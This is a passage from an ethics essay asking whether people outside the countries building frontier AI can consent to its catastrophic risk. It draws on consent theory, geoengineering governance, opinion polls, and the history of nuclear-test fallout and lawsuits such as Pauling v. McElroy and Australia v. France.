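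Consent to surgery has four conditions. The surgeon must tell the patient what could go wrong and how likely it is, and the patient must understand this. The patient must decide voluntarily, without threats or tricks from the surgeon, and must be able to prevent the operation by refusing.

Forecasters disagree so widely that nobody can tell people in Kenya how likely an AI catastrophe is, but that uncertainty doesn't rule out consent. Volunteers can validly consent to a drug trial before anyone knows the side effects, as long as the researchers admit what they don't know. Poor understanding doesn't rule out consent either, although it is common. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that only 12% of adults in Kenya and 14% in India had heard or read a lot about AI in early 2025. Enough time and money could raise those figures.

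No amount of money would give people the power to refuse. A patient who dislikes the odds can decline and go home, but a Kenyan who objects to the risk of an AI catastrophe has nowhere safer to go, and deleting a chatbot from her phone won't protect her. Although nobody is threatening her, her agreement wouldn't be voluntary in any useful sense, because she would be just as exposed if she refused.

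Many of the people at risk can't give or refuse consent. Parents can consent to medical treatment for their children, but normally only if it is in the child's interest, and nobody can ask people who haven't been born.

### A veto for everyone

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family says no. Häggström, a mathematician writing in August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, compares the driver with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman stood to gain more than five minutes, but he was also risking far more than four lives. The driver asked the passengers first, while Altman had asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion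 people who might die.

Häggström stops short of saying that Altman needs everybody's informed consent, though that would be a natural conclusion. His reason is a dilemma described by Sven Ove Hansson, the philosopher who defends fair exchanges of risk. If every affected person has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead. If they don't, some people will bear a risk they never agreed to, and Hansson thinks it is inappropriate to call that informed consent.

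The first half of the dilemma holds, because almost no project could survive if each of eight billion people had a veto. If people decided independently, a project would have even a 50% chance of surviving only if each person's chance of objecting were at most about 1 in 11.5 billion. The real chance would be higher, since some people would object as a joke and others in the hope of being paid to stop.

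A universal veto would also be unfair to everyone who wants the project. A patient who refuses an operation mostly bears the consequences herself, but one person with a veto over smallpox eradication could have left everyone else exposed to the disease.

One could limit the veto to projects with a credible chance of causing extinction. It would then not apply to dams, airports and vaccines, or to most of the progress that Häggström worries about losing. This rule is better, but someone among eight billion people would certainly veto frontier AI, so in practice it would be a ban. People who favour a ban would do better to argue that the risk is too high than to rely on a single person's objection.

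Even a fair yes-or-no question would leave out the alternatives. A patient can ask about another drug or a smaller operation. But if companies present the world with a finished project, nobody can ask for a slower or safer version, which may be what most people want.

Häggström concludes that individual consent is the wrong standard, but that AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". That would require countries to hold elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed, and Häggström says none of this exists.

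Such elections may be hard to arrange, because campaigns talk about what moves voters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. An election about AI would therefore probably focus on jobs. It would also have to be held in the right country, since Swedish voters, however well informed, can't stop a release in San Francisco. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States first and binding international agreements soon after, but American elections will matter most until those agreements exist.

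### Consent to cooling the planet

The most detailed philosophical discussion of planet-wide consent is about solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by, for example, spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody could opt out of that either. Under the Oxford Principles, an influential set of rules for geoengineering research, scientists should notify and consult the people affected and, ideally, get their prior informed consent.

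Wong (2016), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, distinguishes three kinds of consent and finds problems with all of them. Explicit consent is what a surgeon asks a patient for. Observers infer implied consent from people's behaviour, such as the risks they already accept elsewhere. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under specified conditions, whether or not anyone asks them.

Wong also argues that people's choice among them depends on the political system they prefer. Those who think citizens should take part directly in decisions will want explicit consent, while those content with elected representatives may accept hypothetical consent to the institutions. So Wong thinks it is too quick to call geoengineering undemocratic just because people can't decide on it directly. The warning is fair, but it does little to justify AI risk to someone in Peru, who neither takes part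 in the decision nor elects anyone who does.

Reynolds, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Can solar geoengineering be democratically governed?*, deny that democracy includes a right to opt out of collective decisions. No government could collect taxes or provide basic security if citizens could exempt themselves. This is right about citizens, who had a vote and can campaign to repeal a law they dislike. At the global level, they defend deploying solar geoengineering only if the deployment is widely viewed as legitimate. Their argument might show that an American who opposes frontier AI has to live with what Congress decides, but it doesn't show that a Peruvian has to, unless Peru belongs to an institution that made the decision.

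Others have tried to describe such an institution. As Wong reports, David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer at first wanted informed consent for geoengineering experiments, but in 2013 replaced it with a requirement that legitimate institutions represent everyone affected and respect their rights. In *How to legitimately govern geoengineering*, Callies (2019) asks for transparency, a just distribution of benefits and burdens, and fair terms of participation, under which everyone with a legitimate claim to take part would have justifiable influence over the outcome. Callies allows that this influence could be a vote or just a turn to speak. The difference matters to exposed populations because a turn to speak gives them no power to stop anything.

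In *Beware the Toll dodgers*, Gardiner and Obst defend the more demanding Tollgate Principles, which assign decisions to bodies acting for the public worldwide, including future generations. No such body exists. In *Who May Geoengineer II*, Patrick Taylor Smith would ideally want a legitimate global regime too, but thinks one is unlikely to develop.

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that a refusal of solar geoengineering can be overridden if it comes from the main contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis. Even if they are right, their argument doesn't justify overriding a Peruvian's refusal of AI risk. Solar geoengineering is meant to relieve a harm that the refusing countries helped to cause. Peru did very little to create the danger from AI, and frontier AI isn't a remedy for anything Peru did.

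### Using AI as a form of agreement

AI companies could reply that people all over the world already choose to use their products. The polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed people in 21 countries for Google and found that about two in three had used an AI tool. In 20 of the countries, more than half had used one within the past year.

John Locke made a similar argument about government in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), where he held that anyone who travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. People exposed to AI risk have even less choice than Hume's passenger, who can leave the ship, because they remain exposed to an AI catastrophe even if they give up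 AI products.

Tacit consent makes sense when people know that an act counts as agreement and can avoid the risk by not doing it. Someone who buys a ski pass accepts some chance of a broken leg. A student in Jakarta who asks a chatbot to correct an essay has no reason to think she is agreeing to the training of a much more powerful successor. Her subscription may help pay for that successor, which might give her a little responsibility for it, but paying for something doesn't mean consenting to all its risks. The third of people who don't use AI haven't agreed even in this weak sense.

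The other kind of implied consent is inferred from risks people already accept. By this reasoning, perhaps Americans who accept the danger of the roads should accept a similar risk from AI. But they accept that danger in order to get somewhere, they can choose to drive less, and a car crash doesn't kill everyone they know. Wong adds that this method gives too much power to the experts who decide which risks are alike.

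### What people would have agreed to

Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when a patient arrives unconscious. They treat her as she would probably want, because they can't ask.

It is much harder to say what people would want when the risk is to the whole world. The project discussed earlier gives one country's citizens an extra year of life at a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing everyone. One popular way to make the question fair is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. If someone in that position maximises her expected years of life, she gets the same result as the utilitarian calculation. She narrowly refuses the project, but would accept it if the country had a slightly larger population.

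If she is cautious and gives extra weight to the worst outcome, she might refuse in both cases. If she knows she is Peruvian, she will certainly refuse, since she gets nothing. Her answer depends on what a philosopher assumes about her. Wong argues more generally that if such assumptions are what justify the decision, talk of consent may be redundant. And unlike the unconscious patient, most people in exposed populations could be asked.

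### Consent given by governments

States routinely make agreements on behalf of their people, and under international law an unelected government can bind its country by treaty just as an elected one can. Asking the 193 members of the United Nations for consent is much easier than asking eight billion people.

A government's consent is a poor guide to what its people want. Well over a billion people outside China live under governments they have no realistic chance of voting out. Elected governments have interests of their own too. If a company offered a country a data centre in return for its agreement, ministers would get credit for the jobs, while everyone on Earth would share the risk. A government may even be the source of the danger, as when the United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands while governing them as a trustee.

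The veto dilemma also arises between states. If every state has a veto, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people can block a project that the rest of the world wants. If a majority of states is enough, the 97 least populous members of the United Nations, with only about 4% of the world's people, could approve a project on behalf of everyone.

Governments may be better suited to refusing a risk on people's behalf than to accepting one. In *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?*, Hassan (2025) reports that African environment ministers repeated their call for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. Hassan objects that civil society was largely absent from the process, so we can't be sure the ministers spoke for most Africans. But if they were wrong, their successors can change position, whereas a government that wrongly accepts a risk of extinction may have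 no successors. Refusing can also lead to deaths, for instance by delaying new medicines, so the case for making refusal easier than agreement is strongest when agreeing could cause irreversible harm.

### Votes and citizens' assemblies

People can at least express consent directly by voting. At present, only American national elections have much power over frontier AI. The winner of the 2024 presidential election received about 77 million votes, equal to slightly less than 1% of the world's population.

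A world referendum would change that, because four in five voters would come from outside the states building AI. But it would still face Hansson's dilemma. If 51% voted yes, nearly four billion people would face a risk they had voted against. Even with a two-thirds requirement, about 2.7 billion could still be outvoted.

Majorities in democracies often outvote minorities, and this is usually fine, partly because the losers can win next time and undo the decision. They can't undo extinction, so a majority has less authority to risk it than to raise taxes. This supports requiring a much larger majority, but it doesn't establish any specific threshold short of unanimity.

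In a citizens' assembly, organisers pick members of the public by lottery, give them time and access to experts, and ask them for recommendations. The Global Assembly did this with about 100 people from around the world before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow. An assembly on AI could largely deal with the lack of information and understanding. Its members could also propose alternatives, such as a delay or a stricter limit, which voters in a referendum can't do.

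But if an assembly's 1,000 members were chosen by worldwide lottery, each person's chance of selection would be about 1 in 8 million, and everyone else would still not have agreed to anything. An assembly's verdict is better understood as evidence of what people would think if they had a few weeks to study the question. This is a form of hypothetical consent, and it is more trustworthy than a philosopher's guess about their views.

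### "Strong public buy-in"

The best-known attempt to make public agreement a condition of building AI is the Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks) until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the early signatories also included Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute has since counted about 134,000 signatures, roughly one for every 60,000 people alive.

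One strength of this proposal is that it requires both safety and strong public buy-in, so public enthusiasm couldn't make up for a lack of safety. Another is that silence counts as refusal, as it does in surgery, whereas companies now go ahead unless somebody stops them. But the one-sentence text doesn't specify which public has to buy in, how large a majority counts as strong, or who decides whether the buy-in condition has been met.

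The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 5% of them supported the current, unregulated development of AI, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that AI developers hadn't asked humanity for permission, and added that the institute had. But the poll covered only Americans, and about 96% of humanity lives outside the United States. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent.

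### What surveys in many countries show

In surveys, opinion is more mixed outside the United States. Pew Research Center interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 other countries between January and April 2025, and surveyed 3,605 and then 5,023 Americans that spring. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally.

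People in poorer countries are often more optimistic about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* finds that people in Asia and Latin America are, on average, more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI notes that this view became more common between 2022 and 2025 in many of the 30 countries where Ipsos asks about it. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a growing gap between countries in a 2026 poll by the research company Public First, with especially acute worry about white-collar and entry-level jobs in advanced economies.

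Wealth explains only part of the pattern. In Pew's survey, about half of people in both Brazil and the United States were mainly concerned about AI, compared with only 16% in rich South Korea. Survey method matters too. Ipsos relies heavily on online panels, which in poorer countries tend to overrepresent educated people in cities. Pew, which interviewed people face to face in India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that people with less education were generally more worried about AI and had heard less about it.

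It would be patronising to assume that exposed populations would refuse the risk if asked. A person who lives a day's journey from a doctor may have more to gain from AI than someone in California.

But a favourable opinion of AI isn't consent to a risk of extinction. Someone who is glad to have electricity hasn't agreed to live downwind of a badly designed reactor. Pew asked about AI in daily life and Ipsos about products and services, and neither told respondents that their answers might be taken as permission. Some may be relaxed because they think the danger is tiny. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found that AI ranked low among the things people expected to cause human extinction. But people who think a risk is small haven't thereby agreed to bear it if it turns out to be large.

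Poll results on AI catastrophe vary widely with the wording of the question. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, which pools results from several organisations, puts average agreement that AI poses an extinction risk at 28%, based on questions asked in two countries. Average concern about extinction or catastrophe, based on questions asked in ten countries, is 49%, and average concern about superintelligence and loss of control is 62%. These figures show considerable worry, but neither worry nor optimism amounts to a considered decision to refuse or accept the risk.

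Pew's questions about trust relate more closely to who should decide. In the median country, 53% of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. In India, 89% trusted their own government, but it has little authority over most of the companies that build frontier AI.

To count as buy-in from exposed populations, a survey would have to ask specifically about superintelligence and explain what experts think could go wrong. It would also need separate results for each country, so that a large majority in India couldn't hide a refusal in Nigeria. Even then, the states building superintelligence could ignore the results. The condition would protect people abroad only if those states promised in advance to keep the prohibition until people elsewhere approved, and to let someone else judge whether those people had approved.

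## Fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests

Governments have already exposed the whole world to a risk without its consent. From 1945 to 1980, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and radioactive debris (fallout) came down in every country. People with no vote in any of these states went to court to stop the tests. Their cases are the best evidence of what happens when someone complains about a risk that everyone shares.

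### How fallout went round the world

*Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen, Østern and colleagues, 2025) counts 2,069 nuclear tests between 1945 and 2017. Only a quarter took place above ground, in space or at sea, but these released 440 megatons of explosive energy, more than 80% of the total. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, or about 67 Hiroshima bombs. Burkart gives an older total of 545 megatons, so the figures are somewhat uncertain.

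Where the fallout landed depended on the height of the explosion. A fireball that touches the ground sucks up soil or coral, and radioactive atoms stick to the heavy grains. With very large bombs, 50 to 80% of the radioactive debris then falls within a day, mostly downwind. An explosion high in the air drops little debris nearby, because its particles are so fine that they can stay in the upper atmosphere for years while winds carry them around the world.

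Rain eventually brings down the radioactive particles from a test, and some get into food. Cows eat contaminated grass, and people drink the milk. Strontium-90 settles in bones because it is chemically similar to calcium, and iodine-131 collects in the thyroid gland. Nuclear explosions also make carbon-14, which has a half-life of about 5,700 years and ends up in every living thing.

The Soviet Union's tests in 1961 alone released 120 megatons. According to *Fallout from USSR 1961 Nuclear Tests*, a technical report on the doses Americans would receive, nearly all of the tests were air bursts, which scattered radioactive material across the globe. This was better for people near the test sites but worse for everybody else.

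The dose to any one person was small. UNSCEAR, a United Nations scientific committee, has tracked fallout since 1955. Doses are usually given in sieverts, a unit that reflects the harm radiation is likely to do. The average dose from worldwide fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.13 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year and has since dropped to about 0.01. People get around 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources such as rocks and cosmic rays, so fallout added about 5% in the worst year, an increase that officials understandably called negligible.

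### How many people it killed

Scientists usually estimate deaths from radiation doses by assuming that cancer risk is proportional to dose, with no safe level. A common figure is a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert. Someone who received one millisievert from fallout over a lifetime would then have an extra 1 in 20,000 chance of dying of cancer. That is a small risk for one person, but about three billion people were alive in the early 1960s, and if each of them received that dose, 150,000 would die of the resulting cancers.

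The total is larger if it includes people born after the tests. In 1993 UNSCEAR estimated that the tests would eventually give humanity a combined dose (the average dose multiplied by the number of people) of 30 million person-sieverts. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that would cause 1.5 million deaths. People will receive only about seven million of those person-sieverts by 2200, which would cause 350,000 deaths. Nearly all the rest will come from carbon-14 over roughly 10,000 years, in doses far too small to detect against natural radiation.

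Published estimates of deaths from test fallout probably disagree mostly because some include future deaths and others don't. Casey-Maslen and colleagues expect at least two million cancer deaths over time, and think about half a million have already occurred. Makhijani (2025), in *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands*, attributes about 100,000 cancer deaths worldwide to the American tests there, which produced about a quarter of global fallout. That implies about 400,000 cancer deaths from all tests, close to Casey-Maslen and colleagues' figure for deaths so far. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons cites a projection of at least four million premature deaths from cancer and other illnesses.

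"At least" is too strong for a figure that depends heavily on the distant future. Nobody knows how many people will be alive in the year 8000, or whether they will still die of cancer. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who did a similar calculation for carbon-14 in 1958, had to assume a future world population of 30 billion.

The risk per sievert is also uncertain. According to nuclear-news' *US Million Person Study on low dose rate exposures to radiation* (2026), the estimate comes mainly from a study of about 80,000 survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They received their doses in less than a second, while fallout delivers tiny doses over many years. The study also began five years after the bombings, after many people had died unrecorded. If very small doses did no harm, the worldwide toll could be close to zero. Casey-Maslen and colleagues argue that the evidence of harm is strong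 even at low doses, and one of them, Tilman Ruff, told AFP in *They poisoned us* that radiation is much more dangerous than people used to think. A reasonable guess is that fallout has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths so far.

Doctors can't tell which cancer deaths were caused by fallout. About one death in six worldwide is from cancer, so among 20,000 people more than 3,000 would die of it anyway, and one more would die if each received a millisievert of radiation from fallout.

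The dead include citizens of the states that ran the tests. Makhijani (2022) reports a National Cancer Institute estimate that fallout would cause 22,000 cancers in the United States, half of them fatal. Casey-Maslen and colleagues note that infants are about four times as sensitive to radiation as middle-aged adults, and that girls are more sensitive than boys. Averages obscure these differences, and for decades regulators obscured them further by using an adult man as their standard person.

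### The Marshall Islands

People near the test sites faced far more danger than the average person. The United States exploded 67 bombs at Bikini and Enewetak, two atolls in the Marshall Islands, between 1946 and 1958. Their total yield was 108.5 megatons, which Makhijani compares to one Hiroshima bomb every day for 20 years.

The US government chose Bikini as a nuclear test site in January 1946. After church one Sunday that February, Commodore Ben Wyatt asked the islanders to give up their homes "for the welfare of all men", and they could not bring themselves to refuse. There is little reason to think that refusing would have stopped the tests. Within months they were starving on the smaller atoll where the navy had put them.

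In 1947 the United Nations made the United States trustee of the Marshall Islands, with a duty to protect the inhabitants' health. By April 1948, after three tests, the American military had concluded that the weather made most of the islands unsuitable for atomic experiments, but it carried out 64 more there. The worst was the Castle Bravo test of 1954. *Uncompensated Harm* (Pollen, Kanhoush and colleagues, 2026) reports that it spread radioactive debris over 10,000 square kilometres.

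Makhijani reports that even on the atolls officials classed as "low exposure", the average thyroid dose was 60% higher than among evacuees from Pripyat, the town next to Chernobyl. US government scientists have estimated that the tests would cause between 170 and 500 extra cancers among the Marshallese, a small number only because few people lived there. The same rate among Americans of the 1950s would have meant two to six million cancers, roughly 90 to 270 times the 22,000 that fallout was expected to cause in the United States.

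American officials also saw the islanders as a source of data. In 1956 an advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, discussed measuring what radioactive food did to people on Utrik Atoll. According to the minutes, someone said the islanders were "more like to us than the mice".

The United States paid $150 million in full settlement of all claims under the agreement that made the Marshall Islands independent in 1986. A tribunal then awarded more than $2 billion for illness and damage to land, but its fund ran out and most of the awards for land went unpaid. Pollen and colleagues put the islands' trust fund at $700 million, compared with nearly $2.9 billion paid under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, the main scheme for victims inside the United States. More people fell ill in the United States, so the totals aren't a fair comparison per head. But the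 American scheme pays individuals for specific illnesses, while the trust fund has to cover everything.

France has paid €90.8 million in compensation to 1,026 people. Casey-Maslen and colleagues point out that only two of them are Algerian, although France carried out its first nuclear tests in Algeria.

The biggest obstacle for claimants has been proving what caused their illnesses. Pollen and colleagues found that the American and French schemes rejected more than 88% of claims until officials began to presume that radiation had caused certain illnesses. Mary Dickson, who lived downwind of the Nevada test site, said at a UN event in December 2026 that victims everywhere have had to prove that their suffering is real (Karim, 2026, *Survivors, Experts Call for Inclusive, Community-Centered Nuclear Justice at UN Forum*).

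These arguments continue. According to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026), the UN human rights office called in October 2026 for reparations to the Marshallese, the release of classified records, and an acknowledgement from the UN body that let the tests continue. The next month Britain's prime minister authorised an inquiry into the health of servicemen who had witnessed British tests. Kirka (2026), in *UK veterans win 40-year battle for inquiry into Cold War nuclear tests*, puts their number at about 22,000. Casey-Maslen and colleagues found that no nuclear-armed state has formally apologised for the harm its tests caused.

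All these schemes compensate people who lived near the tests or worked on them. The American tests of 1954 also left hotspots as far away as Sri Lanka and Mexico City, but no government compensates people for the worldwide fallout. It's hard to see how anyone could make a claim when one extra death is hidden among thousands of ordinary cancers. For people exposed to a small risk spread across the world, the only realistic option is to prevent it.

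### The Pauling suits

In April 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling and others sued the US Secretary of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission to stop all tests that released radiation. The court heard their case together with one brought by Dwight Heine, a Marshall Islander, and others. Of the 39 plaintiffs, 16 were Marshallese, eight American, seven Japanese and four British, and one each came from American Samoa, Canada, France and Germany. They argued that fallout would injure them, the rest of the world's population and future generations.

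Judge Keech (1958), in *Pauling v. McElroy*, dismissed both suits that July, while the United States was still testing at Enewetak. He held that the plaintiffs hadn't clearly shown that the current tests would do serious harm, or that any such harm outweighed the public interest in national defence. Foreigners living abroad also couldn't use the US Constitution to challenge the tests, because it didn't protect them.

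The plaintiffs also relied on the UN Charter and the trusteeship agreement. Keech replied that these gave individuals no rights they could assert in his court, and that only governments could complain of violations, through diplomacy. This route was useless to the Marshallese, because the United States conducted their foreign affairs. The UN Trusteeship Council had already rejected their petition in March 1956.

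Two years later, in *Pauling v. McElroy* (1960), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal. It held that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to sue, because none had alleged a specific injury. They were protesting "on behalf of all mankind" against a risk they ran "in common with people generally". The judges added that decisions about defence and foreign policy belonged to Congress and the president, and that courts could not review them.

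Under the ruling, the more people a risk threatens, the harder it is for any of them to sue. If a government contaminates a single farm, the farmer may be able to sue, but nobody can if it contaminates every farm.

There is a sensible reason for the rule. If anyone could sue over a danger to everybody, judges would end up deciding defence policy, and voters can remove a president much more easily than a judge. This reasoning is fair for the eight American citizens, but the other 31 plaintiffs could not vote for president or Congress.

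It was an even worse answer to the Marshallese, who had complained that tests on their own islands would contaminate or destroy their food. The appeals court treated all 39 plaintiffs alike, although Keech had considered the Marshallese separately. He held that the other plaintiffs had shown no imminent threat to any legal interest of their own, and he rejected the Marshallese claim on other grounds.

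The United States had stopped testing in October 1958, so David Bazelon, one of the three appeal judges, thought the danger was too remote for an injunction. He wanted to let the plaintiffs sue again if testing resumed, but the other two judges disagreed. In April 1962 the United States began another series of atmospheric tests in the Pacific.

### Australia against France

Governments can sometimes sue where individuals can't. France had been testing nuclear weapons since 1966 at Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia about 6,000 kilometres east of Australia. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each asked the International Court of Justice in The Hague, which hears disputes between states, to order France to stop.

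In the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), Australia based much of its claim on consent. It argued that depositing fallout on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty and its right to decide "whether Australia and its people shall be exposed to radiation from artificial sources". This argument doesn't require proof that anyone fell ill, just as a claim of trespass doesn't require proof of damage. Australia also claimed that all peoples had a right to be free from atmospheric tests, and that polluting the high seas infringed the freedom to use them.

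France refused to appear. It had excluded disputes about national defence when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and it considered this case such a dispute. In letters and diplomatic notes, it maintained that the fallout reaching Australia was negligible. It could cite Australia's own National Radiation Advisory Committee, which had repeatedly concluded in reports between 1967 and 1972 that the French tests posed no danger to Australians' health. France also asked Australia to identify any legal limit on radioactive pollution that it believed existed.

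That was reasonable to ask, because France had signed no treaty against atmospheric tests and no general rule set a maximum dose. Still, on 22 June 1973 the Court voted 8 to 6 for an interim order that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. The evidence did not exclude the possibility of irreparable damage, and that was enough for a temporary order, without a finding that fallout had hurt anyone in Australia.

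The dissenting judges included Louis Ignacio-Pinto of Dahomey (now Benin), who strongly opposed nuclear testing but thought the order had no legal basis. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Ignacio-Pinto* (1973), he argued that under international law a state could do as it liked on its own territory and owed reparation only after it had clearly damaged another state. If the mere risk of harm were enough to make a state responsible, he argued, any state could interfere in advance in the affairs of any other.

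A duty to compensate suits accidents such as a broken dam, where the damage is visible and the owner can pay. It works badly for fallout because nobody can identify the victims, and it gives no protection against extinction.

France continued testing, with one series in July and August 1973 and another from June to September 1974. The president said at a press conference in July 1974 that the 1974 tests would be the last in the atmosphere, and in October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975.

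In December 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled, by nine votes to six, that these statements were legally binding. A state can bind itself by a public promise if it intends to, even if no other state has accepted the promise or given anything in return. Since Australia had wanted the tests to end and France had now promised to end them, the Court found that the claim "no longer has any object" and that there was nothing to decide. It reached the same result in New Zealand's case.

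Australia had got roughly what it wanted. Its attorney-general had worried that the French statements left room for more atmospheric tests, and the judgment ruled those out. But the Court never decided whether one country may drop fallout on another without its consent. It awarded no damages because Australia hadn't asked for any. When France resumed underground testing in the Pacific in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case but failed because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with tests in the atmosphere.

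The most awkward argument against Australia came from the French judge, André Gros, who voted with the majority but for different reasons. Australia's navy and air force had helped Britain test its first nuclear bomb in 1952 on the Montebello Islands, off Australia's north-west coast. More British tests followed in South Australia, and Australian members of parliament went to watch one. In 1962 Australia had said that the United States must be free to test if it thought this necessary for the security of the free world. Gros concluded that Australia couldn't now claim that nuclear testing was unlawful when France did it.

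Gros was right that Australia had a double standard, since it had accepted fallout from allies whose weapons protected it. But this inconsistency didn't make its complaint wrong, and the people at risk may never have shared the government's earlier view. The British tests contaminated land that belonged to Aboriginal people, who hadn't agreed to them. An Australian child born in 1970 hadn't consented to fallout from either the British or the French tests. Gros's objection also doesn't apply to Fiji, which asked to join the case, because it was a British colony during the British tests and had no foreign policy of its own.

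### What ended most of the tests

The main change came in August 1963, ten years before the case in The Hague, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. More than a hundred other states joined.

Public alarm about fallout helped bring about the test ban treaty. The Castle Bravo test had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists measured strontium-90 in milk and children's teeth, and parents could read about the danger in newspapers. Pauling was losing in court, but more than 9,000 scientists signed his petition against testing. ICAN gives protest movements much of the credit for the treaty, as a campaigning organisation might be expected to. But Burkart also links the ban to concern about fallout, and one of the treaty's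 stated aims is to end radioactive contamination. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given both superpowers a reason to want an agreement.

It helped that the treaty still allowed underground tests, which release far less radiation into the air, so its signatories could go on developing weapons. Three-quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place underground. France also switched to underground testing in 1974, and its foreign minister said that French technology had advanced enough to make this possible. One of the judges, Isaac Forster, saw the change as a technical step unrelated to the lawsuit. But the lawsuit may have had some influence, since France was refusing to alter its plans at all in May 1973, and the case probably made the tests harder to defend.

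The Partial Test Ban Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. France and China never joined, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in October 1980. Amendments need the approval of all three original parties, so the countries that had caused most of the fallout can veto any change to the rules. Despite these weaknesses, the average radiation dose from fallout fell by more than 90%, a reduction no court had achieved.

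Courts have done little better since then. Casey-Maslen and colleagues report occasional victories in national courts, but nobody has yet won a remedy for past nuclear testing in a regional human rights court. Most atmospheric tests took place before the main human rights treaties existed, and proving that a test caused a particular illness remains very difficult.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

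A few states exposed everyone else to fallout from their tests, and nobody could avoid it by moving or by refusing to use a product. The testing states also controlled much of the evidence. Pollen and colleagues note that the military organisations that exploded the bombs also monitored the health effects, which gave them an obvious reason not to investigate thoroughly. Frontier AI companies have a similar conflict of interest when they choose their own risk limits.

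But fallout is much easier to measure than AI risk. Australia could collect radioactive dust on its own soil and trace it to a French test. Peru can't collect anything that shows how much danger a model trained in California poses to it, and forecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction differ by a factor of eight. A state that complained about AI would therefore find it hard to use Australia's argument about trespass. It would have to complain about the risk alone, and Ignacio-Pinto thought international law didn't recognise that kind of complaint.

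The two risks are also distributed differently. Fallout gave billions of people separate small chances of dying, so if the usual assumption about low doses is right, it was practically certain that many would die. An *ex post* contractualist can therefore give those deaths their full weight. With AI, everyone shares a single chance of extinction, and most likely there will never be any victims whose deaths the contractualist could weigh, however reckless the gamble was.

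That doesn't make the gamble smaller. Casey-Maslen and colleagues estimate that all fallout will cause a total of two million deaths over thousands of years. A 1 in 4,000 chance of killing everyone now alive has the same expected death toll. Even the more optimistic group of forecasters mentioned earlier put the chance of extinction from AI this century well above 1 in 4,000. If fallout was serious enough to justify a treaty, AI risk is too, unless those forecasts are much too high or AI's benefits are much greater.

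AI probably benefits the rest of the world more than nuclear tests did. The tests did almost nothing for people in Peru or Fiji. Supporters of the tests could argue that nuclear deterrence benefited everyone by preventing a third world war, but it is hard to show that deterrence required hundreds of explosions in the open air. AI already helps people in most countries with their work and schooling, and may one day help cure their diseases. AI companies therefore have a better claim than the French army to be offering a fair exchange of risks and benefits, though they would still have to show that people abroad get a reasonable share of the benefits.

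The nuclear powers stopped most of the fallout by moving their tests underground, and they kept the bomb and nearly everything else they wanted. Nobody has found a comparable way to develop the most powerful AI systems while keeping the danger inside the borders of the country that builds them. Until somebody does, a limit strict enough to protect people abroad may require the states building these systems to give up much more than the signatories of the 1963 treaty did.

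## Greenhouse gas emissions and the countries that did not cause them

Exposed populations' complaint is harder to defend for climate change than for the worldwide fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests, because five governments caused the fallout, while every country and nearly everyone alive emits greenhouse gases. If millions of people each add a trace of the harm, perhaps nobody is responsible for it. The industries that burned the coal and oil also produced vaccines, fertiliser and cheap steel, so people in poor countries may have got something in return. Companies that build frontier AI could offer the same two excuses.

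### Who emitted the gases and who is in danger

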